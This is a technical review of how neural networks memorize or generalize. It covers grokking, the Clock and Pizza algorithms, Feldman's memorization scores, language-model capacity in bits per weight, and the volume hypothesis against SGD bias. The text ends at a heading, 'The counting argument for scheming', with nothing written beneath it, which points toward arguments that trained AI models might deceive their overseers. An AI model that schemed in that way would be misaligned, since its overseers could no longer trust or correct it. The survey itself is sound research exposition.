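*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises the question of whether smaller weights lead a network to the rule or finding the rule allows the weights to shrink. Smaller weights also make each training step larger relative to the weights, and the paper argues that this relative step size is what matters. When the experimenters kept the weights from shrinking by repeatedly rescaling them to their original size, the networks still generalized quickly and reliably.

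Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, instead attribute the delay to a mismatch in how training and test loss change with the size of the weights. As the weights get larger, the training loss falls and then stays low, while the test loss falls and then rises again. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training set long before its weights reach the range that works on new inputs. Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) lists another proposal, in which rounding errors in the softmax stop learning once the network has memorized the training set.

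Newer work also supports the importance of weight decay and the amount of data. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes a sweep by Manir and Rupa in which weight decay mattered more than the type of network. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measures a threshold in the share of questions used to train a network with only about 12,000 weights, and likens that threshold to Varma and colleagues' critical size.

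The largest sweep is in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), with 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23. Every run trained on the same 368 of the 529 questions, and only the learning rate and weight decay differed. With a learning rate of 0.87 and a weight decay of 0.000033, the network ended with more than 90% training accuracy but less than 90% test accuracy. With a learning rate of 2.36 and a weight decay of 0.00012, it ended above 90% on both. So the training settings can determine which solution a network has at the end of a run, even with identical data. This doesn't necessarily contradict Varma and colleagues, whose threshold concerns the solution training reaches given enough time. Weaker weight decay slows the change from table to rule, so a short run may end before it happens.

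### Removing the memorized answers

In the previous experiments, the memorized answers were all correct, so the rule could replace them. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on half of the questions in addition modulo 97, with 35% of the training labels replaced by random ones that no rule could produce. Without any regularization, the network fitted nearly all the labels, including about 1,600 wrong ones, and still answered nearly all new questions correctly.

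Since the rule uses waves, a unit that contributes to it should have periodic weights. Doshi and colleagues split each unit's weights into waves and measured how concentrated they were with the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = (sum of the fourth powers of the wave strengths) / (sum of their squares)²

If one of four waves has strength 1 and the others have strength 0, the ratio is 1. If all four have strength 1, the ratio is 4/16, or 0.25. The trained network's units fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios.

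They then removed units one at a time. When they started with the least periodic units, accuracy on the wrong labels fell, while accuracy on new questions and on correctly labeled training questions stayed high. When they started with the most periodic units, accuracy on new questions fell, but the network kept returning the wrong labels it had memorized. Each group could therefore function without the other, which is much better evidence of separate storage than merely finding that removing some units lowers accuracy.

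Weight decay changed how much the network memorized. These are the results for the same data and the same level of corruption:

| Weight decay | Wrong labels memorized | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| 5 | Some | 70–90% | Near 100% |
| 15 | None | About 65% | Near 100% |
| 20 | None | Near chance | Near chance |

With a weight decay of 15, the network gave the true answers to the questions that had wrong labels, so it had the highest training error of the three networks that generalized. With a weight decay of 20, the network learned the rule and then lost it as the penalty shrank its weights toward zero.

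Networks trained with batch normalization could match the scores of those trained with a weight decay of 15, returning none of the wrong labels and answering new questions almost perfectly. But weight decay had turned nearly all the memorizing units into periodic ones, whereas batch normalization left them in place and reduced their output. Two networks with the same training and test accuracy can therefore differ in whether they still contain memorizing units.

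Doshi and colleagues could sort the units only because they knew the rule is periodic. Liu and Lu looked for a method that doesn't require such knowledge. With 80% of the labels wrong, they recovered near-perfect test accuracy by extracting the right frequencies from the network. When they divided the network into a generalizing part and a memorizing part without using frequencies, the generalizing part was more accurate than the whole network but much less accurate than the extracted frequencies. They conclude that the rule is spread across many units, so the clean division that Doshi and colleagues found may not hold under heavier noise.

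### Clock and Pizza

Even when a network learns a rule, it may not be the one researchers expect. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two different procedures, which they call the Clock and the Pizza. Both represent the numbers as points on a circle, but the Clock adds the angles of the two points, while the Pizza averages the points themselves.

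On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 5 and 9 lies inside the circle, at 210° and 0.5 from the center. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, so the answer is again 2. The point halfway between 0 and 2 lies at 30°, which also doubles to 60°. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the center, so the network only needs to find the line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the point.

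The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The halfway point of 1 and 7 is the center of the circle, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The score for an answer c shows this weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is 0.5 for 5 + 9, 0.866 for 0 + 2, and 0 for 1 + 7. A network can make up for a small factor by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

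Which procedure a network learned depended largely on attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions in its input. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza only needs absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from none to normal and saw a sharp change from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock.

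The networks in this comparison answered every test question correctly, so test accuracy could not distinguish them, but their exact scores could, even without examining the networks' internals. In a typical Pizza network, the score of the right answer depended heavily on the difference between the two inputs. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

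Many networks did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and about 6–12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those solutions for later study.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number from its remainders, and so aren't really different algorithms. On a 12-hour clock, the hours that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11. The hours that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both lists. The numbers modulo a prime such as 59 can't be split into exact groups like these, so each unit responds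 instead to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. The groups for several frequencies overlap at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues found units of this kind in both types of transformer and in MLPs. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise proposes that these networks compute the same geometric map through different intermediate steps.

Whether the networks use one algorithm or two therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The shared template is a real discovery, but the networks aren't interchangeable. When Zhong and colleagues reduced each network to its three main circles, the Clock network still answered every question correctly, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%.

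## Rules and memorized exceptions in one network, including language models

A network can memorize some examples and apply a rule to others, as Doshi and colleagues' addition network did, and as image networks trained on partly corrupted labels did in 2016. In these experiments, the researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had planted them. With ordinary data, nobody knows in advance which labels a network has to memorize, so researchers need a way to measure memorization for each example.

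### A memorization score for each example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, introduced the measure of memorization mentioned earlier. For training example i, the score is

mem(i) = P(the network gives i its label, with i in the training set) − P(the same, with i left out)

The probabilities are over repeated training runs, which differ in random choices such as the starting weights. Suppose a photograph gets its label in 95% of the runs that include it and 20% of the runs that leave it out. Its score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so the networks' answer depends mostly on having trained on that photograph. A more typical photograph might get its label in 99% of runs with it and 97% of runs without it, for a score of 0.02. A single network can have the same training loss on both photographs.

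Averaged over the training set, the first probability is the training accuracy, and the second is roughly the accuracy on new examples. The average score is therefore roughly the generalization gap. It would be about 0.9 for Inception on random CIFAR-10 labels and about 0.24 for a network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy.

### Why good accuracy can require memorizing rare cases

Feldman treats each class as a mix of groups. Bird photographs, for example, can be grouped by species, angle and background. A few groups are common, but a long tail of rare ones can make up much of the data. Many groups will therefore appear only once in the training set.

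Suppose a network can't label a group correctly until it has seen a member of it. If the group makes up about 1/n of all data, where n is the number of training examples, memorizing its only training example can raise test accuracy by about 1/n. If the group is far rarer, memorizing that example gains almost nothing. But nobody can tell from one example how common its group is, so a training procedure that skips the useless examples will also skip useful ones.

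The expected gain from fitting such an example is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once:

τ = (average of α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹) / (average of α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹)

where α is a group's frequency and the averages run over the possible frequencies. If a group seen once is equally likely to have a frequency of 1/n or 0.01/n, τ is about 0.5/n.

Feldman calculates τ for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 groups and n = 50,000 training examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. A procedure that guesses among ten classes on those examples gets 90% of them wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points (0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47) to the lowest achievable error, about 15% here.

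The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind, its label is the best guess available, even if it is wrong. If many similar examples have a different label, the network can infer the right one, and memorizing the wrong label may do harm.

The argument also assumes that fitting one example changes the network's answers for the rest of its group. Memorizing an example would not help a lookup table that recognizes only exact copies to label new photographs, but it could help a nearest-neighbor classifier a lot. So the kind of memorization that helps involves some generalization.

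As evidence, Feldman cites results by Papernot and colleagues with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the trained network. Private training reached 98% test accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for ordinary training. These results fit Feldman's argument, but private training also adds noise, which may lower accuracy in other ways.

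### Measuring the scores with thousands of networks

Feldman then tested the idea with Chiyuan Zhang, the first author of the 2016 random-label paper. Leaving out one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs. For *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), they instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100, each time using a random 70% of the training set. Each ImageNet photograph was in the training set of about 1,400 networks and missing from about 600, so Feldman and Zhang could use the same networks to score every photograph.

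About 32% of the ImageNet training images scored 0.3 or more for memorization. Images with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled. Removing the 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images were therefore more useful than average, but the total difference in accuracy was less than a point.

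Feldman and Zhang also measured influence, which is how much including a training image raises the chance of a right answer on a particular test image. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15:

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|
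| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 1,298 |

Most of these test images depended on a single memorized example, as Feldman's argument predicts. Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs (at most 1,015 of 50,000) lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

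This is strong evidence that memorizing some labels improves accuracy on new images. Part of the benefit comes from flaws in the datasets, because pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and these mostly showed similar but separate scenes.

The study is weaker evidence that networks memorize *because* it helps. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had a memorization score above 0.25, and at least 94% of them had no strong measured influence on any test image of their class. Feldman's argument allows for a lot of useless memorization, since nobody can identify the useful cases beforehand, but a training procedure that fits every training example would produce the same pattern.

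Arpit and colleagues found that regularization can hinder the fitting of random labels with little harm on real data, which suggests that memorization isn't necessary. Feldman and Zhang reply that those regularized networks still memorized many random labels and fitted nearly all the correct ones, so the networks may have kept enough capacity for the rare cases.

### A model of rules and facts

In Feldman's account, memorization is useful because it improves test accuracy. But some memorized information is valuable in itself, such as the name of a capital city or the past tense of "go". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a task that rewards both generalization and memorization.

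Each input is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and takes the sign. With probability ε, the input is a "fact", and its label is +1 or −1 by chance. The learner doesn't know which examples are facts. It gets two scores:

- memorization error: the share of facts in the training set that it labels wrongly
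- generalization error: the share of new inputs on which it disagrees with the rule

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and 100 of them are facts. About 50 of the facts will agree with the rule by chance. A learner that applies only the rule has a generalization error of zero, a memorization error of about 50% and a training error of about 5%. A lookup table that gives a default answer for inputs it hasn't stored has a memorization error of zero and a generalization error of about 50%.

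This is the same training problem as ordinary label noise, but forgetting a random label now counts as a failure in the scoring.

A linear model can't do well on both. Weak regularization favors the facts, and stronger regularization favors the rule up to a point, but no setting makes both errors low. Adding spare capacity helps. Farné and colleagues analyze kernel methods, which work by similarity to the training examples. A simple similarity measure, or kernel, that shows why spare capacity helps is

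K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

where ρ is about 1 for an input compared with itself and close to 0 for two unrelated inputs. With 10,000 numbers per input, a typical ρ between different inputs is about 0.01 in size, so bρ² is only 0.0001b. For an input and itself, it is b. The second part therefore works almost like a separate table entry for each training example. The first part is also small between different inputs, but its sign depends on whether they point in similar directions, so it can add up over many examples to form the rule.

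With any b above zero, the model can fit every fact as regularization approaches zero. Whether it also learns the rule as well as such a model can depends on the balance between the two parts. For squared error, the best ratio is

b/a = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

The best ratio is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts and 5.28 when half are. If b is smaller than this, the model needs some regularization to learn the rule best, and it then forgets some facts. If b is larger, the model remembers the facts even at its best setting but learns the rule less well. At the best ratio, it learns the rule best and remembers the facts without regularization. With 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per input number, its generalization error is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method.

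For any fixed share of facts above zero, the kernel model's generalization error with squared loss eventually halves when the data quadruples, while the best possible error falls to a quarter, so the ratio between the two errors grows with more data. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a network that learns its own features could match the faster rate and still remember the facts.

To be solvable, the model assumes that the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, the rule is linear, the features are fixed, and the number of examples and the length of the inputs grow to infinity together. Its exceptions are also more random than real facts. For example, someone who has forgotten the capital of France still knows that it is a city.

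To get closer to real networks, Farné and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs, with cats against dogs as the rule and 1,228 randomly labeled automobiles as the facts. They trained convolutional networks, froze all but the last layer, and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularization. With untrained features, the amount that worked best on new cats and dogs left many automobiles with the wrong label. With features from a trained four-layer network, the best amount still reproduced every automobile's label. However, the facts in this experiment could be identified from the pictures, whereas in the theoretical model the inputs don't indicate which examples are facts.

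### The same loss from recall or prediction

Separating facts from rules is harder in language models, because the model has to predict every token of a text. The loss on a whole text, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the text.

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) compares a model's loss on training strings with its loss on new strings from the same artificial language. A model that has learned nothing about the language needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits per string, because each string requires six choices among 60 options. In one version, the grammar allows two million strings, so a model that has learned the grammar perfectly needs log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.93 bits.

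Suppose a model's average loss on its training strings is 20.93 bits. It may have learned the grammar perfectly, or it may have learned no grammar and stored 14.51 bits about each string. The average loss on new strings would be 20.93 bits in the first case and at least 35.44 bits in the second. If the average training loss were 12 bits instead, the grammar alone could not explain it.

Real language has no known grammar that gives such an exact limit. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and states its 31 digits. A model could complete the text by recalling the digits or by calculating them. They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the data:

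unintended memorization of a text = log₂ p(text, trained model) − log₂ p(text, reference model), or 0 if this is negative

If a sentence takes 5 bits to encode under the trained model and 60 under the reference model, the trained model has memorized 55 bits about it. If it takes 5 bits under both models, the low loss counts as generalization under this measure.

The estimate depends on the reference. For real text, Morris and colleagues used either a model of the same size trained on the whole dataset or a stronger model. If the reference has also memorized a sentence, it would hide the trained model's memorization of that sentence. The estimate can also miss recall in a model that lacks general knowledge. In the artificial language, with perfect grammar as the reference, the model that stored 14.51 bits per string would score zero.

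It is also hard to separate recall from prediction with other tests. Wei and colleagues point out that "exact memorization", which measures how often a language model predicts the next token correctly, is just accuracy. They also describe counterfactual memorization, which extends Feldman's score to language models by comparing how well models trained with and without a text perform on it. This method needs no separate reference model, but it requires many training runs.

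### Random text and bits per weight

Morris and colleagues removed the ambiguity by training on random text, much as Zhang and colleagues had trained on random labels. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704. No sequence helps predict another, so a model that can encode a training sequence in fewer than 704 bits must have memorized information about it.

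The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 design, ranging from 100,000 to 20 million weights, for a million steps each. As they added sequences, the number of bits a model stored rose and then leveled off. They took the highest number as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with a million weights could therefore store the equivalent of about 5,100 such sequences.

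Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. This suggests that training uses little of the extra precision for storage. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per weight from invented biographies, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. It can't store most of that text word for word, though it may store some passages completely.

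### When the text exceeds the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text after removing duplicates. The models memorized training sets small enough to fit within their capacity. As the amount of data approached that capacity, the loss on new text rose. Once the data exceeded it, that loss fell quickly, and memorization relative to the stronger reference model declined.

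The paper suggests that a model without room to store every text has to share information between texts, which leads it to general patterns. The paper calls this change "grokking", but here it happens as the dataset grows. In Power and colleagues' experiments, the dataset stayed the same and the change came with longer training.

They also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checked whether they continued it exactly. Models with very small training sets completed every sequence. With large training sets, the success rate leveled off above zero, at nearly the rate for text the models had never seen, so exact completion was no evidence of recall. It can be better evidence when the passage is long and distinctive, like those a model stopped reciting after Merullo and colleagues edited its weights.

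Loss also becomes less useful for telling whether a text was in the training set. Morris and colleagues predict that a test based on loss would do no better than guessing on an average text for models trained on at least 100 tokens per weight. Such models could still memorize unusual or repeated texts.

### Disputes over capacity

The 3.6-bit figure is a lower bound, because different or longer training might store more. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how storage grows with training. A model with 2.2 million weights stored 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They also tested LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, which stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight. The amount stored per weight differed by half between adapters of similar size, depending on which layers they modified,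 so the number of weights alone doesn't determine capacity.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the view that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris, capital of, France". They tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data. The smallest width that stored every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The researchers attribute earlier findings of linear growth to short training and limited tuning.

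The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Basareh and colleagues count the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers separately from the table that gives each entity its own list of weights. That table grows with the number of entities, which in their setup grows with the number of facts. If entities and facts grow in proportion, the total number of weights grows roughly as N log N for N facts. The amount of information in the facts also grows roughly as N log N, which would be compatible with a fixed number of bits per weight.

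Basareh and colleagues also found that transformers needed less capacity when some facts followed from others. For example, because "A is married to B" implies "B is married to A", a network can store one fact and derive the other. A network can therefore use both memorization and rules even on a task that consists entirely of recall.

A network with enough capacity to memorize its training data may learn the underlying rule instead. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight in small transformers trained on random labels. At that rate, memorizing half of the division table modulo 113 takes about 55,000 weights, but some larger networks learned the rule without first memorizing the table. Learning the rule was consistently delayed only in even larger networks, around the size at which they could fit an equally large set of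 random labels as quickly as they learned the rule. The match wasn't exact, but it suggests that speed matters as well as capacity. Limited capacity may push a network toward general patterns, as Morris and colleagues propose, but a network can learn them without that limit.

### Equal accuracy, different storage

Tan and colleagues also compared two ways of training the same adapter on three-digit addition. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the right answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones. Both methods reached about 94% accuracy on new questions.

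To measure storage, Tan and colleagues calculated how many more bits each adapter saved on its training answers than on new ones. They then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other questions. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. Both are small, at most a tenth of a bit per example.

The difference was much clearer in a second task, where the model had to copy a detail from a record in the question. The training data also contained secret codes that appeared only as answers. Both methods reached 100% accuracy on new records, but the model stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes under supervised fine-tuning and none under GRPO. GRPO learns only from answers that the model produces, and the model almost never produced the codes.

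## Which solution training selects, and what safety arguments infer from it

The starting weights can determine which solution a network reaches, even when the data, the loss and the algorithm are the same. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained image networks first on random labels and then on the true labels. The networks fit the true labels perfectly but did much worse on new images than networks trained only on the true labels.

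### Starting from memorized labels

Liu and colleagues made several copies of every training image, blanked out a random part of each copy, and gave each copy its own random label. They trained a network on these copies until it fitted them all or stopped improving. Then they continued training it on the original images with the true labels, and compared it with a network that started from random weights.

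These are the test accuracies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Added to SGD while training on true labels | Ordinary start | Random-label start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

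With plain SGD, the two networks differed by almost 29 points on new images. Liu and colleagues saw the same effect in four architectures on four datasets, with a drop of up to 40 points on CIFAR-100. The drop was larger when they made more randomly labeled copies of each image. Maennel and colleagues had found that training on random labels first can help a network learn faster afterward, but they used different images in the second round of training.

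Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization matters far more than people had thought. The table partly supports this. Regularization repaired most or all of the damage from a bad start, but plain SGD from an ordinary start reached 84.8% without it. Momentum also closed nearly the whole gap by itself, although it doesn't penalize complicated solutions. It does enlarge steps that keep pointing the same way, to about ten times their normal size with the setting used here. Liu and colleagues note that an unusually large learning rate might let plain SGD escape the bad start, so larger steps may explain some of the repair.

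They also measured how far the weights moved, as a fraction of the size of the final weights. From an ordinary start, plain SGD moved the weights 0.95 to fit the true labels and 0.87 to fit the random ones. From the random-label start, it moved them 0.21 to fit the true labels, which suggests that it adjusted the bad solution instead of replacing it. With all three additions, the distance was 12.4, but weight decay inflates this figure by shrinking the final weights. Shrinking every weight to a tenth of its size would alone give a distance of 9.

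### Counting functions and counting weight settings

Ordinary training starts from random weights and usually avoids these bad solutions. One explanation is that good solutions have much more volume, where a solution's volume is the share of all possible weight settings that produce it. Under this *volume hypothesis*, most of the weight settings that fit the training data also work on new data. The rival explanation is that SGD itself is biased toward good solutions.

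Counting the functions that fit the training data can give a very different result from measuring the volume of parameter settings that produces each one. In the four-bit example, sixteen labelings fit the twelve training strings, and one of them is the first-bit rule. Suppose a machine has five settings, each 0 or 1, and the first is a switch. When the switch is 0, the machine copies the first bit of every string and ignores the other four settings. When the switch is 1, it returns the stored labels for the twelve training strings and uses the other four settings as its answers for the four unseen strings.

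All 32 combinations of settings fit the training data. Sixteen have the switch at 0 and follow the rule. The other sixteen produce each of the sixteen labelings once, including the rule's.

| | Each function equally likely | Each combination of settings equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the first-bit rule | 1/16 (6%) | 17/32 (53%) |
| Chance of any other given labeling | 1/16 (6%) | 1/32 (3%) |
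| Expected test error | 50% | 25% |

The rule gets its volume from the settings it ignores, but volume can just as easily favor a bad solution. If the machine answered 0 to every unseen string when the switch was at 0, the lookup table with default 0 would have 17 of the 32 combinations and the rule would have only one. The expected test error would return to 50%.

Neither count includes the training procedure. Suppose this procedure changes a setting only when the machine gets a training string wrong. Every combination of settings already fits the training strings, so the machine keeps its starting settings. In the original design, it ends with the rule 53% of the time from a random start, but only 6% of the time if the switch is first set to 1. Liu and colleagues did something similar to real networks by first training them on random labels.

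### Evidence that volume does most of the work

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues directly compared SGD with random sampling in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained networks on 10,000 MNIST digits to tell odd from even, and treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers. More than half have between 47 and 53 errors, so a function chosen uniformly at random would do no better than guessing.

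The researchers trained a fully connected network up to a million times from different random weights and counted how often each function appeared. They also estimated how often each would appear if someone drew weights at random and kept only those that fit the training set. Drawing random networks until one fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so they based the estimate on a Gaussian process approximation, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

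The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the network's bias toward functions that generalize comes mainly from its design, before any training, and that SGD only adjusts this bias. The agreement held for several other optimizers and datasets. But the tasks had only two classes, and the Gaussian process may approximate narrower networks less well.

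There is also a theorem about the random sampler. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights someone draws uniformly from all the bounded settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d could explain the data, then the chance of a wrong output on a new input is, with high probability, at most about

w × d × W × D / n

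up to logarithmic and constant factors. Doubling W doubles this limit but roughly quadruples the number of weights. The proof works much like the toy machine. A large network can contain the small one in a huge number of ways, because many of its other weights can vary without changing the outputs much.

Madhow and Wang extend the result to data in which an adversary has altered a share ε of the labels. The limit is then about W × ε when the training set is large enough. For a network 100 units wide with 1% of the labels wrong, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The theorem is therefore of little use for the heavily corrupted datasets in the random-label experiments. It also describes a sampler that nobody could run, so it can show that good solutions don't require a clever optimizer, but not that SGD finds them for the same reason the sampler does.

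### Evidence that SGD adds something

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) sampled real networks at random. Their "guess and check" method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and repeats until the network classifies every training image correctly. This is feasible only for tiny training sets, because pure guessing would fit 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 tries and 32 labels once in about 4.3 billion. They used a network with more than 10,000 weights and 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The sampled networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

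In slides on the work, Chiang and colleagues say they compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling each layer's weights, and that SGD would otherwise do much better. They also report that wider networks found by guess and check generalize better.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced the match to a poor choice of starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had also started SGD from weights between −1 and 1, which makes the network's scores very large. As soon as every training answer is right, the loss is close to zero and the gradients are tiny, so SGD practically stops. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer changes the size of the scores but not the answers.

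Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check to tell 0 from 7, using 16 images. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same. Making the networks wider improved SGD but left the average accuracy of guess and check mostly unchanged. The earlier finding about width came from how Chiang and colleagues rescaled the loss, and another rescaling reversed it. Making the networks deeper hurt guess and check, and it either hurt SGD or had no effect on it, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

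If every function that fits the 16 images were equally likely, the expected accuracy would be 50%. Weighting functions by volume raises it to about 83%, and SGD adds another 13 points. Volume therefore accounts for about 33 of the 46 points between guessing and SGD in this experiment. Peleg and Hein are right that SGD has a helpful bias of its own, but the architecture already favors good solutions.

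They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. Although these networks already fit the training set, SGD improved almost all of them, and they ended up about as good as networks trained from an ordinary start. Plain SGD didn't reach that level from Liu and colleagues' random-label start. A random network that happens to fit 16 images seems to be a much better starting point than one that has memorized thousands of arbitrary labels.

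The size of the training set may explain why Mingard and colleagues found so little difference between SGD and random sampling. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images in ten classes. Testing randomly chosen weights would take far too long, so they used a random walk through the weight settings. The more often the walk has visited a combination of training and test accuracy, the less likely it is to enter that combination again. The size of the correction needed to even out the visits shows how many settings produce each combination.

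Across three architectures and two datasets, the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This is consistent with the large advantage found with 16 images and the near absence of one with 10,000, although networks with two-valued weights may not be typical. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan et al., 2025) likewise found good solutions that training is unlikely to reach because their volume is too small, and showed that their relative volume grows with more data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) found that the volume around individual trained networks was smaller for those that overfit.

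Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume explains generalization at all. Whether a solution generalizes depends on both the network and the new data. Saying that training finds good solutions because it is likely to find them would be circular. They prefer to say that network designs make simple functions common, and that simple functions often suit real data. The second version of the toy machine illustrates their point, since its largest volume belonged to a simple default answer that was wrong half the time.

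### "Only trained to predict the next token"

People often argue that a language model can't be reasoning, planning or representing what a text is about because it is only trained to predict the next token. The usual reply is that training scores the network's predictions without specifying how the network computes them.

The random-label experiments support the view that the training objective alone doesn't determine what a network computes. Zhang and colleagues trained the same network architectures with the same kind of loss on true labels and on random ones. The networks trained on true labels learned rules that worked on new images, while those trained on random labels memorized the answers. But because the labels differed, the objective and the data together might still determine the computation. Liu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence against that possibility. Their two networks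 finished training on the same images and true labels with the same loss function, but gave different answers on thousands of new images.

A more careful version of the original argument is that training changes the weights in ways that tend to lower the loss, so a computation that never helps to predict text is unlikely to develop. This constraint is fair but weak. Predicting the next token of a worked sum, a legal argument or a chess game can benefit from arithmetic, logic or a record of the board, so the constraint doesn't rule out most of the disputed abilities. We can also infer little from it about computations that matter only rarely. A computation that reduces the loss by 5 on one token in a million lowers the average loss by 0.000005, which nobody would notice.

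The random-label result doesn't establish that language models reason, or that a model with a very low loss must understand its text. Morris and colleagues' capacity estimates rule out word-for-word storage of a very large training set, but a model could still combine stored text, rough shortcuts and general procedures in many ways.

The phrase is also out of date for most chatbots, because developers train them further with rewards for whole answers. The same reasoning still applies, because those rewards depend on the answers and not on the process that produces them.

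### The counting argument for scheming

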